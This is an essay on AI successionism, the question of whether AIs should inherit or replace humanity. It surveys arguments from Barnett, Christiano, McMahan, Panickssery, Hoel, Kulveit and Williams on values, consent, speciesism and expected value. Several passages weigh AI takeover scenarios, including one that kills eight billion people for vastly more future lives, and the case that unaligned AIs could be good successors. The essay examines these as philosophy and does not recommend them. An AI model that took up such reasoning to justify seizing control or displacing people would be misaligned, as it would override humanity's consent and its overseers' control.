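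Christiano's essay gives a reason to object even to an AI successor that enjoys making paperclips. He distinguished being a moral patient from wanting good things to happen, and thought that what an AI wants matters far more in the long run than whether it is a moral patient. If nobody is trying to create good experiences, there will probably be few of them, even if the AI happens to enjoy its work. Christiano found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit as to imagine AIs spreading through space and making strange art, as people do when they think of AIs as humanity's children.

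He thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. One candidate was a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer simulation and had shown in tests that it would offer control to others in the same way. He tentatively guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing to align them, but said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

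In 2024, a critic who worked on AI safety made a related argument against Barnett, saying that nearly all the value in the future would come from people or AIs who set out to create it, so the average human's lack of interest matters less than it seems. Suppose 10 per cent of people want to use vast amounts of computing power to create good lives, while the other 90 per cent compete for status by buying land on Earth or the finest-looking stars. The 10 per cent could buy most of the computing power cheaply, because the others would hardly want it. Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whether the motive behind it is selfish or altruistic. The critic answered that selfish beings would create far fewer others to be happy.

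Another critic put the case for human control in a toy model. Imagine a million possible values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, since some humans are utilitarians. An aligned AI that weighted these equally would give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random set of S values. The chance that utilitarianism is in the set is S/1,000,000, and its weight if it is there is 1/S, so its expected weight is

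(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000.

A utilitarian should therefore prefer the human set by a factor of a thousand, however many values the AI has.

The model can include Barnett's expectation that training on human text will bring AIs' values much closer to humans' than a random draw would. If an AI picks up the human mix of values with probability p and otherwise draws its values at random, the expected weight is p/1,000 + (1 − p)/1,000,000. When p is one half, the human advantage falls from a thousandfold to about twofold. The gap therefore depends almost entirely on how well training passes on human values, which has nothing to do with species.

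Barnett also thought utilitarianism was simple enough for many kinds of mind to come up with, as different civilisations might each come up with pyramids. The critic thought humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an AI.

Neither of them had much direct evidence, and Barnett took this to support his view. But not knowing which of two futures is better doesn't mean they are equally good. If we know that one civilisation contains people who want to create good lives, and know nothing about the other, we have at least a weak reason to choose the first.

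The critic who expected value to come from deliberate effort also said that if he shared Barnett's low opinion of how humans would use their resources, he would want humanity to willingly hand most of them to a carefully designed AI whose moral views people could agree were reasonable. Mogensen (2023) describes a similar standard in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the future need not mind if later beings have very different bodies and minds, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons".

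### A gamble on one very good outcome

AIs could have a higher expected value than humans even if they would probably do worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a human future is worth 1 and an AI future has the following prospects.

| AI future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience at all | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| As good as the human future | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
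| A hundred times as good | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | | 10.4 |

There is a 90 per cent chance that the AIs do no better than humans, including a 50 per cent chance that there is nobody to benefit. The AI future still has more than ten times the expected value of the human one, and 96 per cent of that value comes from the 10 per cent chance that the AIs do better than humans. If AIs could at best equal humans, the expected value would fall to 0.5, half that of the human future. For the two futures to have equal expected value, the better-than-human outcome would have to be worth six times as much as the human future. Two utilitarians could therefore agree about the odds of machine consciousness and still disagree about succession, because only one of them thinks minds much better than human ones are possible.

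Barnett used this kind of reasoning in the 2024 exchange. He imagined someone who was certain that humans are conscious but only 70 per cent sure about AIs, and replied that AIs might still have the higher expected value if they produced more value from the same matter or energy. To match humans in expected value, AIs would need to produce about 1.43 times as much value as humans if they were conscious.

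Including a bad outcome of the same size reverses the conclusion. Moving ten of the fifty percentage points from "no experience" to a future of suffering worth −100 lowers the total to 0.4.

The table also leaves out the chance that humans would create such excellent minds themselves. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that keeping humans in control preserves the option, because humans can still let AIs spread through the universe if that turns out to be good. If r is the chance that humans would do this and make the future a hundred times as good, the human future is worth 1 + 99r, which exceeds 10.4 once r is above 9.5 per cent. Barnett replied that this argument arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. He is right that an option is worth nothing to people who will never use it. But r is a forecast of what humans will do, and a utilitarian can estimate it without giving humans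 any extra weight.

An impartial person need not rank futures by expected value either, and Mogensen leaves open whether expected value is the right way to value an uncertain future. One standard model of risk aversion squares the probability of reaching each higher level of value. The AI future in the table then scores 0.5² × 1 + 0.1² × 99 = 1.24, only slightly more than the human one.

"A hundred times as good" could mean a vast number of AIs whose lives are barely worth living. Mogensen describes people who go through life in a stupor and occasionally hear a slightly pleasant jingle. Total utilitarianism implies that enough such lives would be better than a smaller civilisation of flourishing people, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Someone who rejects this conclusion can object to replacing humans with a vast number of mildly contented AIs, but the objection doesn't apply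 to AIs with rich and happy lives.

### Lives that nobody has to create

The hundredfold outcome has no value if creating happy beings has none. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Many people find this intuitive about children. A couple who decide not to have a happy child wrong nobody, but it would be terrible to have a child knowing that its life would be agony. On this view, AIs that do not exist have no claim to be created, however happy they would be, but any suffering they would experience counts fully against creating them.

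Future humans, like future AIs, do not exist yet, so the asymmetry gives no reason to prefer them. People who accept it can still care about people alive today, but this does not always mean opposing risky AI. Barnett cited models by the economist Chad Jones in which the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, large gains could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption soon stops mattering, only much smaller risks are worthwhile, unless AI also makes people live longer.

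Mogensen shows that the asymmetry also protects living people less than it seems to. His example, which builds on work by the philosopher John Broome, has two people, one of whom may never exist. Here that person is an AI, and the numbers stand for lifetime wellbeing.

| Outcome | Living human | Possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same two individuals exist in each, but C has more total wellbeing and perfect equality. So C cannot be worse than A, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet the human is worse off in C than in A, and the only other difference is that C contains an AI that nobody had a reason to create. Mogensen, following Broome, calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", since adding a good life can cancel out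 something bad.

It can also cancel out good things. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore find it hard to show that human survival makes the world better overall, even if there are other reasons to value it. The example does not show that killing the human would be acceptable, since she loses only one unit of wellbeing. But the asymmetry alone does not rule out sacrificing humans for AIs, and it gives no reason to object to AIs that take over after the last humans have chosen to have no children and died of old age.

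### Killing persons and replacing them

The help could come from a principle about killing. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan asks when it is permissible to kill one being and create another that would have at least as good a life. Peter Singer has argued that this can be permissible with animals that are not self-aware, but not with persons, who want to go on living. McMahan mostly agrees with Singer's conclusion but thinks his arguments fail.

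McMahan considers a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. This view would rule out trading living people for new ones. But it also implies that creating a being whose whole life is misery is not bad in itself, since that being would not otherwise have existed. McMahan finds this unacceptable. An opponent of AI successors who relied on the view would likewise have no objection to creating AIs that suffer.

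McMahan's own account begins with the strength of a being's interest in staying alive, which depends on how much good its future holds and how closely its present mind is connected to its future one by things like memories and plans. Adults have a very strong interest in staying alive. McMahan also thinks we have some reason to create happy beings, but a much weaker one than our reason to respect the interests of those already here. He compares saving a 20-year-old who would live to 80 with creating someone who would live to 60. Each choice adds sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong.

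The difficulty is that if the reason to create a life has any weight, enough new lives will outweigh one existing person. Suppose an AI takeover killed eight billion people and led to 10²³ good lives that would otherwise never exist. Bostrom estimates that our supercluster could hold that many people. The interests of the living would outweigh the creation of those lives only if saving a life mattered more than twelve trillion times as much as creating one.

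McMahan's solution is a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, even for a greater good. The constraint is not absolute, because he thinks replacing a person might be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, though he expects these never arise in practice. He was not writing about AI, but the prospect of 10²³ happy successors looks like such a condition, so someone who wants to forbid a takeover on that scale needs a stricter constraint.

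The strength of the constraint depends on a being's psychological capacities, not on whether it is human. McMahan accepts that human fetuses and newborn infants are replaceable in some circumstances. By the same reasoning, killing a self-aware AI with memories and plans would be about as hard to justify as killing a human adult. McMahan argues in *Suffering and Moral Status* that beings with no psychological connection between one moment and the next are replaceable, so an AI of that kind would have much less protection.

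McMahan's view is fairly favorable to AI successors if nobody is killed. In Shiller's proposal, humans stop having children, and McMahan agrees that there is a reason to create a better-off individual instead of a different, worse-off one. But he warns against applying conclusions about cases where the number of people stays the same to cases where it changes. Replacing each human child with one happier AI keeps the number the same, but Shiller would need a further argument for replacing each child with a hundred AIs.

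### Consent and legitimacy

AIs could also take over without killing anyone, leaving people comfortable but with no say in what happens to them. Many people would object that they had never agreed to this. They could still object if the AIs governed well, just as a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating against her will even if the operation succeeds. They could also object that a few developers would be deciding for eight billion people. One commenter on Barnett's 2024 post put preferring AIs to humans in the same category as committing crimes for utilitarian reasons, because so many people would oppose it.

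Neither complaint depends on the rulers being machines. A company that used perfectly obedient AIs to rule everyone else would be just as illegitimate, even though humans would still be in charge.

How much consent is enough depends on what people are consenting to. A majority vote might justify a government in which AIs make most of the decisions, especially if voters could later reverse it, but no vote could justify killing the minority who opposed it. Complete replacement is harder to agree on, because if even a few people insisted on having children, respecting their choice would probably mean that some humans always remained. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the objection from consent would no longer apply. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* holds that one may reasonably deny that extinction of this kind would be bad.

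AIs might also come to own almost everything through trade. If they earned their money honestly and humans sold them land at prices both sides accepted, then under many theories of property no one's rights would be violated, even if humans ended up owning very little. Someone could still object that the original owners did not understand where the sales would lead, or that later generations lost their share without being asked.

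Rights would also limit what humans may do. A person who rejects AI successors can refuse to create them without wronging anyone, but once sentient AIs exist, it is harder to reject them without wronging them. *AI Wellbeing* argues that it would be wrong to make an AI worse off without an offsetting benefit. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* asks whether destroying an AI that is a moral patient would be comparable to killing an animal.

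## What opponents say about their own reasons

Barnett inferred his opponents' motives from a gap in their arguments, but some opponents have described their own motives, and several say openly that they favour humans. When Page called Musk a speciesist in 2015, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", according to a Business Insider report that Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?*. Other opponents have since written longer accounts, mostly on blogs, and their reasons differ more than "pro-human" suggests.

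### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, who often argues against successionism online, published a frank account of her reasons in 2025. The objection she hears most often is that it is arbitrary to define value so that only biological humans can have it. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but says her opposition doesn't depend on it. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks is biologically hardwired.

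She draws a comparison with family. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she rejects choosing extinction because the successors would be better.

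In the discussion under her post, she said it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. But she expected most people to want the right to prefer their own families, and to want their species to continue, so they could work together to prevent humanity's end. This is partiality rather than strict speciesism, because she does not claim that human lives count for more from every standpoint.

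The family example doesn't clearly show partiality, because killing or sterilising strangers to make room for better people would also be wrong. Her partiality is clearer when she says she would rather have humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets, more slowly and with less total wellbeing, than have a well-aligned AI replace them.

She does not want humans to stay as they are. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, and nobody was replaced at any point. She would be fine with chimps turning into humans this way. But she would object if the chimps had raised llamas for meat and the llamas had become clever, peacefully sterilised the chimps and taken over the planet, however good the llamas were.

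She also considered two faster routes:

- Someone uploads her family to a computer and simulates their evolution at enormous speed, and their descendants then come out and repopulate the world. She thought this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and everyone in it lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, and not only as a means of producing grandchildren.
- She edits her own genes one at a time until she has become her own remote descendant. She was unsure about this but leaned towards yes, provided she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

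She thought neither was realistic. In her view, evolution is already a reliable way to improve, and the risk of getting a faster way wrong is too high.

If uploads can belong to Panickssery's "kind", the word cannot mean a biological species. In the cases she accepts, the line of descent is unbroken and each stage approves of the next. One commenter argued that anyone content to be replaced by their grandchildren is already a successionist and is only arguing about the terms. The same commenter asked whether DNA, shared culture or a continuous chain of free choices made someone her kind, and whether an alien adopted by her grandchildren would count. Another commenter, who did not claim to speak for her, answered that "my kind" meant friends, loved ones and people who share a certain Enlightenment morality. Some AIs could fit that description. Two people who both say they stand by their own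 kind may therefore disagree about which successors to accept.

Panickssery's requirement that each stage endorse the next is also unclear. One commenter wrote that his 2010 self would have been horrified by how much he had changed by 2025, and that he had resisted the changes for months, but that he now endorses them completely. Requiring approval beforehand would forbid some changes that people would later be glad of, while accepting approval afterwards would allow almost any successor that was pleased with how things had turned out.

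Another commenter came closer to strict speciesism. He derived ethics from evolution and reasoned that suffering is bad because it is a close proxy for whatever harms an evolved creature's wellbeing and fitness. Since AIs are not alive and did not evolve, he concluded that a world containing only AIs would have no value. He still based moral value on being alive rather than being human, though he thought human suffering was particularly bad from a human point of view.

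### Whether a hardwired preference needs a defence

One of Panickssery's critics claimed to have a hardwired preference too, for defeating and hurting anyone who opposed the critic vigorously, and to work very hard to suppress it. The critic's point was that having an innate drive is one thing and endorsing it is another. A defender of Panickssery called the comparison misleading, since aggression sabotages other things that people want, while a preference for one's own kind need not. The critic disagreed. The critic also wanted joy in all its forms and many different kinds of mind, and a world with no room for sentient AIs might sacrifice both. (The critic was not a successionist, and hoped for a world with plenty of humans and plenty of AIs.)

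The critic is right that being innate doesn't justify a preference, but it doesn't discredit one either. Panickssery seems to have thought about her preference and kept it, so the objection is more useful to readers who share her reaction and have not yet asked whether it conflicts with anything else they care about.

A different commenter denied that the preference needed any defence. The commenter argued that people want humanity to continue much as they want to stay alive, and that it makes no difference if biology is the cause. Both are final preferences, meaning that people want these things for their own sake. The commenter held that final goals "need no justification" and have moral weight simply because someone has them. The critic answered that people could drop this preference if they came to find AIs more lovable than humans. The commenter replied that a final preference can still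 change.

This answers the demand that Panickssery give a further reason for wanting humanity to continue, but it works equally well for someone whose final preference is for a universe full of machines or for people of their own race. The commenter got from "I want this" to "you should not prevent it" by using a preference-utilitarian argument, also raised against Barnett, that AIs that don't exist have no wishes to count. But preference utilitarianism is impartial, so it would also count the wishes of successionists, and those of AIs once any existed.

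### Territoriality and the forest

In 2026, the blogger who writes No Set Gauge also argued that people need not justify their goals to the universe. The blogger recommends "a certain territoriality", in which people are free to protect themselves, take ownership of their part of the universe and resist attacks on it. In the blogger's view, they and their descendants are free to go on living and holding power even if someone has "proved" that something else would be better.

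The same essay includes a parable in which a "forest successionist" approaches a person enjoying a walk in a forest and offers something much more forest-like, made of plastic plants and drones. The walker prefers real plants and, when asked why, mentions that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The forest successionist promises advanced plastic plants with more of each of these properties, and accuses the walker of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

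The walker cannot list everything that is good about a forest, and listing what is good about happiness or love is harder still. A replacement designed from such a list might lose something nobody thought to write down. The blogger makes the same complaint about people who say complexity is what really matters. On one standard mathematical definition, complexity is greatest when everything is random. Entropy is no better, because it is highest in a dispersed cloud of gas.

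This argument in the essay gives no extra weight to humans. An AI that was unsure what it valued would have the same reason to distrust a replacement built from a list. Someone could accept this argument or the one about territoriality without accepting the other.

One critic objected that plastic plants made the parable too easy. Loggers have already cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and less than 1 per cent of the original forest remains in the East, so the forest in the parable is probably already a poor one. The critic imagined a better forest, with redwood-sized trees that have natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms to light the way at night, bears that never attack anyone, and no mosquitoes. The critic would happily replace many worse forests with this one, but not every forest, because variety is valuable.

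The critic then described a successor of the same sort. Decades from now, someone might know an AI so compassionate and poetic that they would rather leave it as their descendant than have a child. They would choose it out of ordinary affection, without any grand theory of value. The critic asked why people who expect to feel this way eventually, without having been tricked or addicted, shouldn't change their minds now.

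The critic is right that a replacement can be better than the original. But people could walk through the new forest and compare it with the old ones the critic would keep. If AIs replaced all humans, no human would be left to notice what was missing. So the parable is a better argument against replacing everyone at once than against ever creating a successor.

The same critic also thought territoriality was self-defeating. If people may pursue their goals without justifying them, so may the founders and employees of AI companies, whose goal is to build powerful AI. The AIs could then claim the whole universe on the same principle. A rule against aggression might not stop them, since humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights. This is a serious problem if territoriality is only a permission, because everyone has it and the strongest will win. The blogger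 could reply with another principle from the essay, that self-determination makes democracy legitimate. This principle gives people a complaint against companies that decide the future for them, but the complaint is about consent, and an impartial person could share it.

Another reader opposed successionism but thought the forest successionist was clearly right. This reader felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to the AIs that might exist instead, and said neither were "us". Asked whether they would therefore toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, the reader said they had no plans for children and preferred to work on other things, including robots. Panickssery expected most people to share her wish for human descendants, but this opponent of succession did not.

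### Staying human

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to protect a way of living. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he calls humanness "an innately moral quality" that matters over and above happiness. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged and very happy but have no real human relationships. Hoel, who ends by repeating "Humans forever!", treats keeping humanity human as an axiom.

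Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective word, and proposes a "Shakespeare Test" to make it slightly less so. A future civilisation passes if it still resembles something in Shakespeare and its members could still appreciate him. People who lived on other planets or had abolished disease and even death could probably pass. He expects genetically designed people to fail, because parents would choose intelligence and athleticism over empathy, and their children would despise everyone else. A group mind formed by linking human brains would also fail.

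Hoel seems to care more about particular values and relationships than about the species, although his slogan sounds like loyalty to it. He rejects designed people, even though they would be human descendants with human bodies. He also objects impartially that AIs might be extremely intelligent and feel nothing. His reasons would not seem to rule out a conscious AI that loved Shakespeare.

Another of his arguments is weaker. He says present-day ethics cannot judge a truly alien society, any more than it can judge lions. If so, nobody can call such a society bad, yet he calls several of them horrors. One reader also disagreed with him about humans. This reader thought humanness was the first thing to get rid of, because short-sightedness and devotion to family were driving other species extinct.

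Sigal Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium for Vox, wrote that she had seen more and more people come to think humans should accept being obliterated if a more valuable species could take their place. She asked "more valuable to whom?" and argued that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic vantage point from which AIs could be worth more than humans. She does not want to preserve the species unchanged, and points out that humans have always altered themselves, with the diet that came with farming even reshaping their jaws. But it bothered her that classical humanism has no good answer about which technological changes to embrace and which to refuse.

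A utilitarian could agree that value is always value to someone. A happy AI's life would be good for the AI, and utilitarians would add this to what is good for everyone else. To argue against replacement, Samuel needs to say either that nobody can add up value this way or that humans may favour themselves when the total goes against them. The first is a claim about value that an impartial person could accept, while the second is partiality toward humans.

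### Opponents with several reasons

The September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers attacks the influence of utilitarians at AI companies. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* (2026), a discussion among effective altruists, attributes the essay to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Like Panickssery, he appeals to family. He criticizes Peter Singer for admiring Paul Farmer, a doctor who considered it a failure of empathy to love his own daughter more than other children. Hendrycks wants people to care more about those they are closely connected to, and he calls humans "team humanity".

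Hendrycks's other main reason is democratic. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control, utilitarian employees might still release an AI capable of taking over because they thought the limits would prevent too much future wellbeing. Hendrycks argues that letting a worldview most people reject guide the technology would be profoundly undemocratic. This objection is based on consent, so it would also apply if the employees were trying to impose human rule on a society that had voted for AI rule.

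One participant in the discussion complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that too. As with Shiller's argument, it can be reasonable to reject a premise because of what it implies. But the slave owners' confidence in rejecting impartiality came from their own interests, and humans have an obvious interest in not being replaced. Another participant worried that caring more about those one is connected to could justify sexism or racism, since people may feel closer to their own sex or race.

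Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, mostly discusses why people come to support succession. He thinks the idea spreads because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who builds AI may know the arguments that it could be catastrophic and still want to see themselves as the hero. They may also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or be used to thinking that progress is good. Believing that humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable lets them stop feeling torn.

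In an appendix, Kulveit gives his own reasons for opposing succession. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to use force or trickery. He also argues that people do not understand consciousness or value well enough to risk an irreversible loss, and that the present generation has no right to decide for all future humans. Finally, he says that going extinct would betray the ancestors who struggled to get humanity this far. This last reason appeals to loyalty, but the others mostly concern consent and caution. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover.

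### Reasons found after the verdict

A commenter thought Kulveit had conceded too much. The commenter guessed that even if someone proved that humans had reached the limit of their intelligence, most people still wouldn't want their biological descendants to dwindle to nothing while AIs prospered. If so, their opposition doesn't depend on humanity's unfulfilled potential, though they can give it as a reason.

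Alexander describes something similar in himself. Even when he imagines successors that meet all his conditions, such as consciousness and an interest in art, he finds "a residual core of resistance that bothers me". To explain it, he imagines aliens who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth, and concludes that rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is more advanced. He would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace humans by force. Concern for these rights may well have been behind his resistance all along, but he came up with this explanation after feeling the resistance, and attachment to humans could have produced the same feeling.

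Kulveit also chose reasons that he thought could spread. He calls them "counter-memes" and says he considers them both true and "viable". Another commenter spent an hour turning them into slogans. Someone who publishes reasons to win an argument may hold them sincerely, but also chooses the ones they expect to persuade people, and appeals to consent will persuade more readers than a private attachment would.

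Kulveit's explanation of his opponents could also be applied to his own side. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit said he had somewhat overlapping concerns about belief in AI doom. Another commenter wondered whether being nearly certain of doom was comforting, because further bad news would hardly hurt and one's own efforts would not affect the outcome. Showing that the other side's reasons are convenient is not enough for either side to discredit them.

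Self-reports are better evidence when the writer had a reason to say something else. Panickssery says that she prefers her own kind, even though many of her readers regard species as morally irrelevant. She could have avoided the charge of bias by discussing only consent or the risk that AIs feel nothing, so she is probably telling the truth. An impartial argument addressed to the same readers is weaker evidence of its author's motives, because an opponent who is partial toward humans would also have reason to use it.

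Panickssery, Hoel and the others chose to write about succession, mostly for readers who already follow arguments about AI, so their essays don't show how common each motive is. Even among readers of Kulveit's essay, one commenter gave a reason that had little to do with value or species. The commenter instinctively felt that people who did not make preventing succession their top priority did not value the commenter's life, or even wanted the commenter and their loved ones dead.

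## Is favouring humans a prejudice? Williams and his critics

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had already defended Panickssery's preference for her own kind in a lecture near the end of his life, published after his death in 2003 as *The Human Prejudice*. He was arguing about animals, mainly with Peter Singer, who thinks that favouring humans over other species is a prejudice like racism. But Williams ended with a story about aliens who are wiser than humans and decide that humans must change or go. That story fits AI successors better than it fits animals.

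### Williams's argument

Williams reasons roughly as follows.

1. There is no cosmic point of view. The universe does not rank humans high or low, because it does not rank anything.
2. Humans do have a point of view, and from there humans matter a great deal. Someone who gives them special weight need only mean that they matter more to us.
3. "It's a human being" can be a basic reason. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send all the help they can, without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the people inside are.
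4. Racism and sexism have a different structure. Few racists thought that "he's black" was reason enough. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which were false and served their own interests. People who favour humans don't usually rely on a further claim of this kind.
5. Critics who replace "human" with "rational and self-aware" are no better off. If those qualities matter because humans value them, humans also value being human. If it is simply better for the universe to contain them, the cosmic point of view has come back.
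6. So favouring humans is a form of loyalty. People can argue about its merits, as they do about other loyalties, but it involves no mistake about humanity's place in the universe.

Williams thought the critics had made the mistake themselves. *The Human Prejudice*, a University of Oregon notice about the lecture, quotes him as saying that their view involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

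Step 1 is also awkward for some successionists. Page reportedly called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If Williams is right, nothing is desirable to the cosmos, so Page would have to say who is supposed to desire it.

Step 5 is less secure. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* question whether a critic needs the cosmic point of view. Someone who thinks that humans are not more important than other creatures is also judging from a human point of view. She may care about suffering wherever it occurs, and think on reflection that species is a poor reason to care less. Williams has shown that the universe doesn't support her view, but it doesn't support his either.

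Step 4 doesn't settle much by itself either. Williams admits that a critic could take the lack of further reasons as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. But he points out another difference from racism. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. With animals this is the only question there could be, since no animal can ask for a justification or understand one. AI systems can already do something that looks very much like both, so this difference does little to justify favouring humans over AIs.

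### Aliens who would manage or remove us

Williams thought science fiction usually made encounters with aliens too easy. If the aliens want to destroy us, we defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to stop and debate their rights. If they have come to help, and we recognise what they do as help, there is no problem. In one of his harder cases, the aliens are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live very closely with us.

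In Williams's main case, the aliens are reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans, and have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians probably among the collaborators. The resisters will say "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists defend being Basque. He thinks people already have this concept of loyalty to their species and use it whenever they give humans special consideration. They never need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

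In Williams's harsher version of the case, the aliens study human history and conclude that, because human prejudices are incurable, nothing in this part of the universe will improve until humans are gone. Williams does not say they would be right, but he argues that anyone who has tried to give up every human prejudice might have to agree with them, and could not rule out that any reluctance to agree was another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

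The managers resemble the AIs in a handover, who run a civilisation in which humans survive, and the later aliens resemble the AIs in a replacement. The question leaves out a third kind of person, who resists because the aliens have no right to remove anyone. She would side with the aliens if humans had invaded their planet. Williams comes close to this position when he says that principles shared by all rational beings might recommend a non-aggression pact and living at a distance. He doesn't develop it, perhaps because the opponents he had in mind were utilitarians, who would find it hard to oppose removing humans if that really did the most good.

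### Singer and equal consideration

Singer's objection to speciesism starts from the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests the same weight whoever has them. Under this principle, if someone can spare either a human or an animal the same amount of pain, the human's species is no reason to choose the human. Singer thinks that racism is wrong because it violates this principle, and that speciesism violates it in the same way.

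Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, so Singer can still give self-aware beings more protection against being killed. A self-aware AI would get the same protection. If it had much more to gain or lose than a human, its interests would outweigh the human's.

Kokotajlo asked what strict utilitarians say when pressed about AI takeover. Singer, a utilitarian though not necessarily a strict one, had already answered a similar question about Williams's aliens. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes his 2009 reply to Williams. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide that humans had to be removed. But if removing them really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and say "I'm on the side that does what is right". He was accepting human extinction to prevent something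 terrible, which is a weaker position than accepting it to make room for happier beings.

Williams also attacked the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows everything and cares about all suffering equally. Utilitarians use this figure to correct for human bias. Williams thought that taking on every creature's suffering at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide them would annihilate the planet if they could. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both answered that this would follow only if the observer ignored happiness, and Singer has never held that happiness should be ignored. Christopher Grau, a philosopher who defends Williams, replies that no amount of pleasure would console anyone who felt all that pain. He compares this to the scene in Dostoevsky's novel where Ivan Karamazov asks whether one would build a happy world on the torture of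 a single child.

An impartial person doesn't have to feel what the observer would feel, even if Grau is right about what that is. A health official can count every patient equally when handing out a scarce vaccine without sharing all their pain. Williams shows that nobody could love all creatures equally and stay sane. That is a good reason not to demand such love of people in their daily lives, but a weaker reason to let a whole species' favouritism determine who inherits the world.

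### Savulescu's objections and Grau's replies

Savulescu's 2010 essay is about what ordinary humans owe to radically enhanced or posthuman beings, so it is closer to the subject of AI successors than Singer's work on animals. He calls Williams's lecture the most sophisticated defence of favouring humans, but argues against nearly all of it.

Savulescu first argues that a racist could drop the false claims about intelligence and treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity. The difference in step 4 would then disappear. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, and never said they must work that way. He adds that for many people, concern for humanity is at least as basic as anything they could use to justify it. This is a fair account of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's point. A racist who said only "he's one of us" would be more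 honest than one who invented differences in intelligence, but just as wrong. If loyalty to humans is better than loyalty to a race, it must be for some reason other than its structure.

Savulescu also objects to Williams's internalism, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He argues that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. He thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they want. Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and commitments as motives and gave imagination a large role in deliberation, so deliberation might still lead an indifferent parent to care. And if some reasons do hold whatever people want, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

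Grau is right that the theory of reasons cannot settle whether favouring humans is a prejudice, but it does affect what humans could say to an AI successor. If Williams's theory is correct and the AI has no motives that could lead it to care about humans, then it has no reason to spare them, and telling it how much they suffer would not give it one.

Savulescu's most frequent objection is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can interbreed with whom, and neither has any moral significance. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and already includes attitudes about how to treat one another. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too thinks Williams had more than biology in mind.

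Savulescu and Grau disagree about what to conclude from a thought experiment in which half the people on Earth turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. Savulescu expects that nobody would much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau agrees that nobody would mind, but thinks this is because everyone would still regard the silicon people as human.

Grau's answer makes the preference for humans less arbitrary, but also a weaker objection to AI successors. If silicon people can be human because they have lived among us as neighbours and relatives, being made of silicon does not exclude a machine. An AI that people had lived with for generations might count as one of us, while one that arrived suddenly and took over would not.

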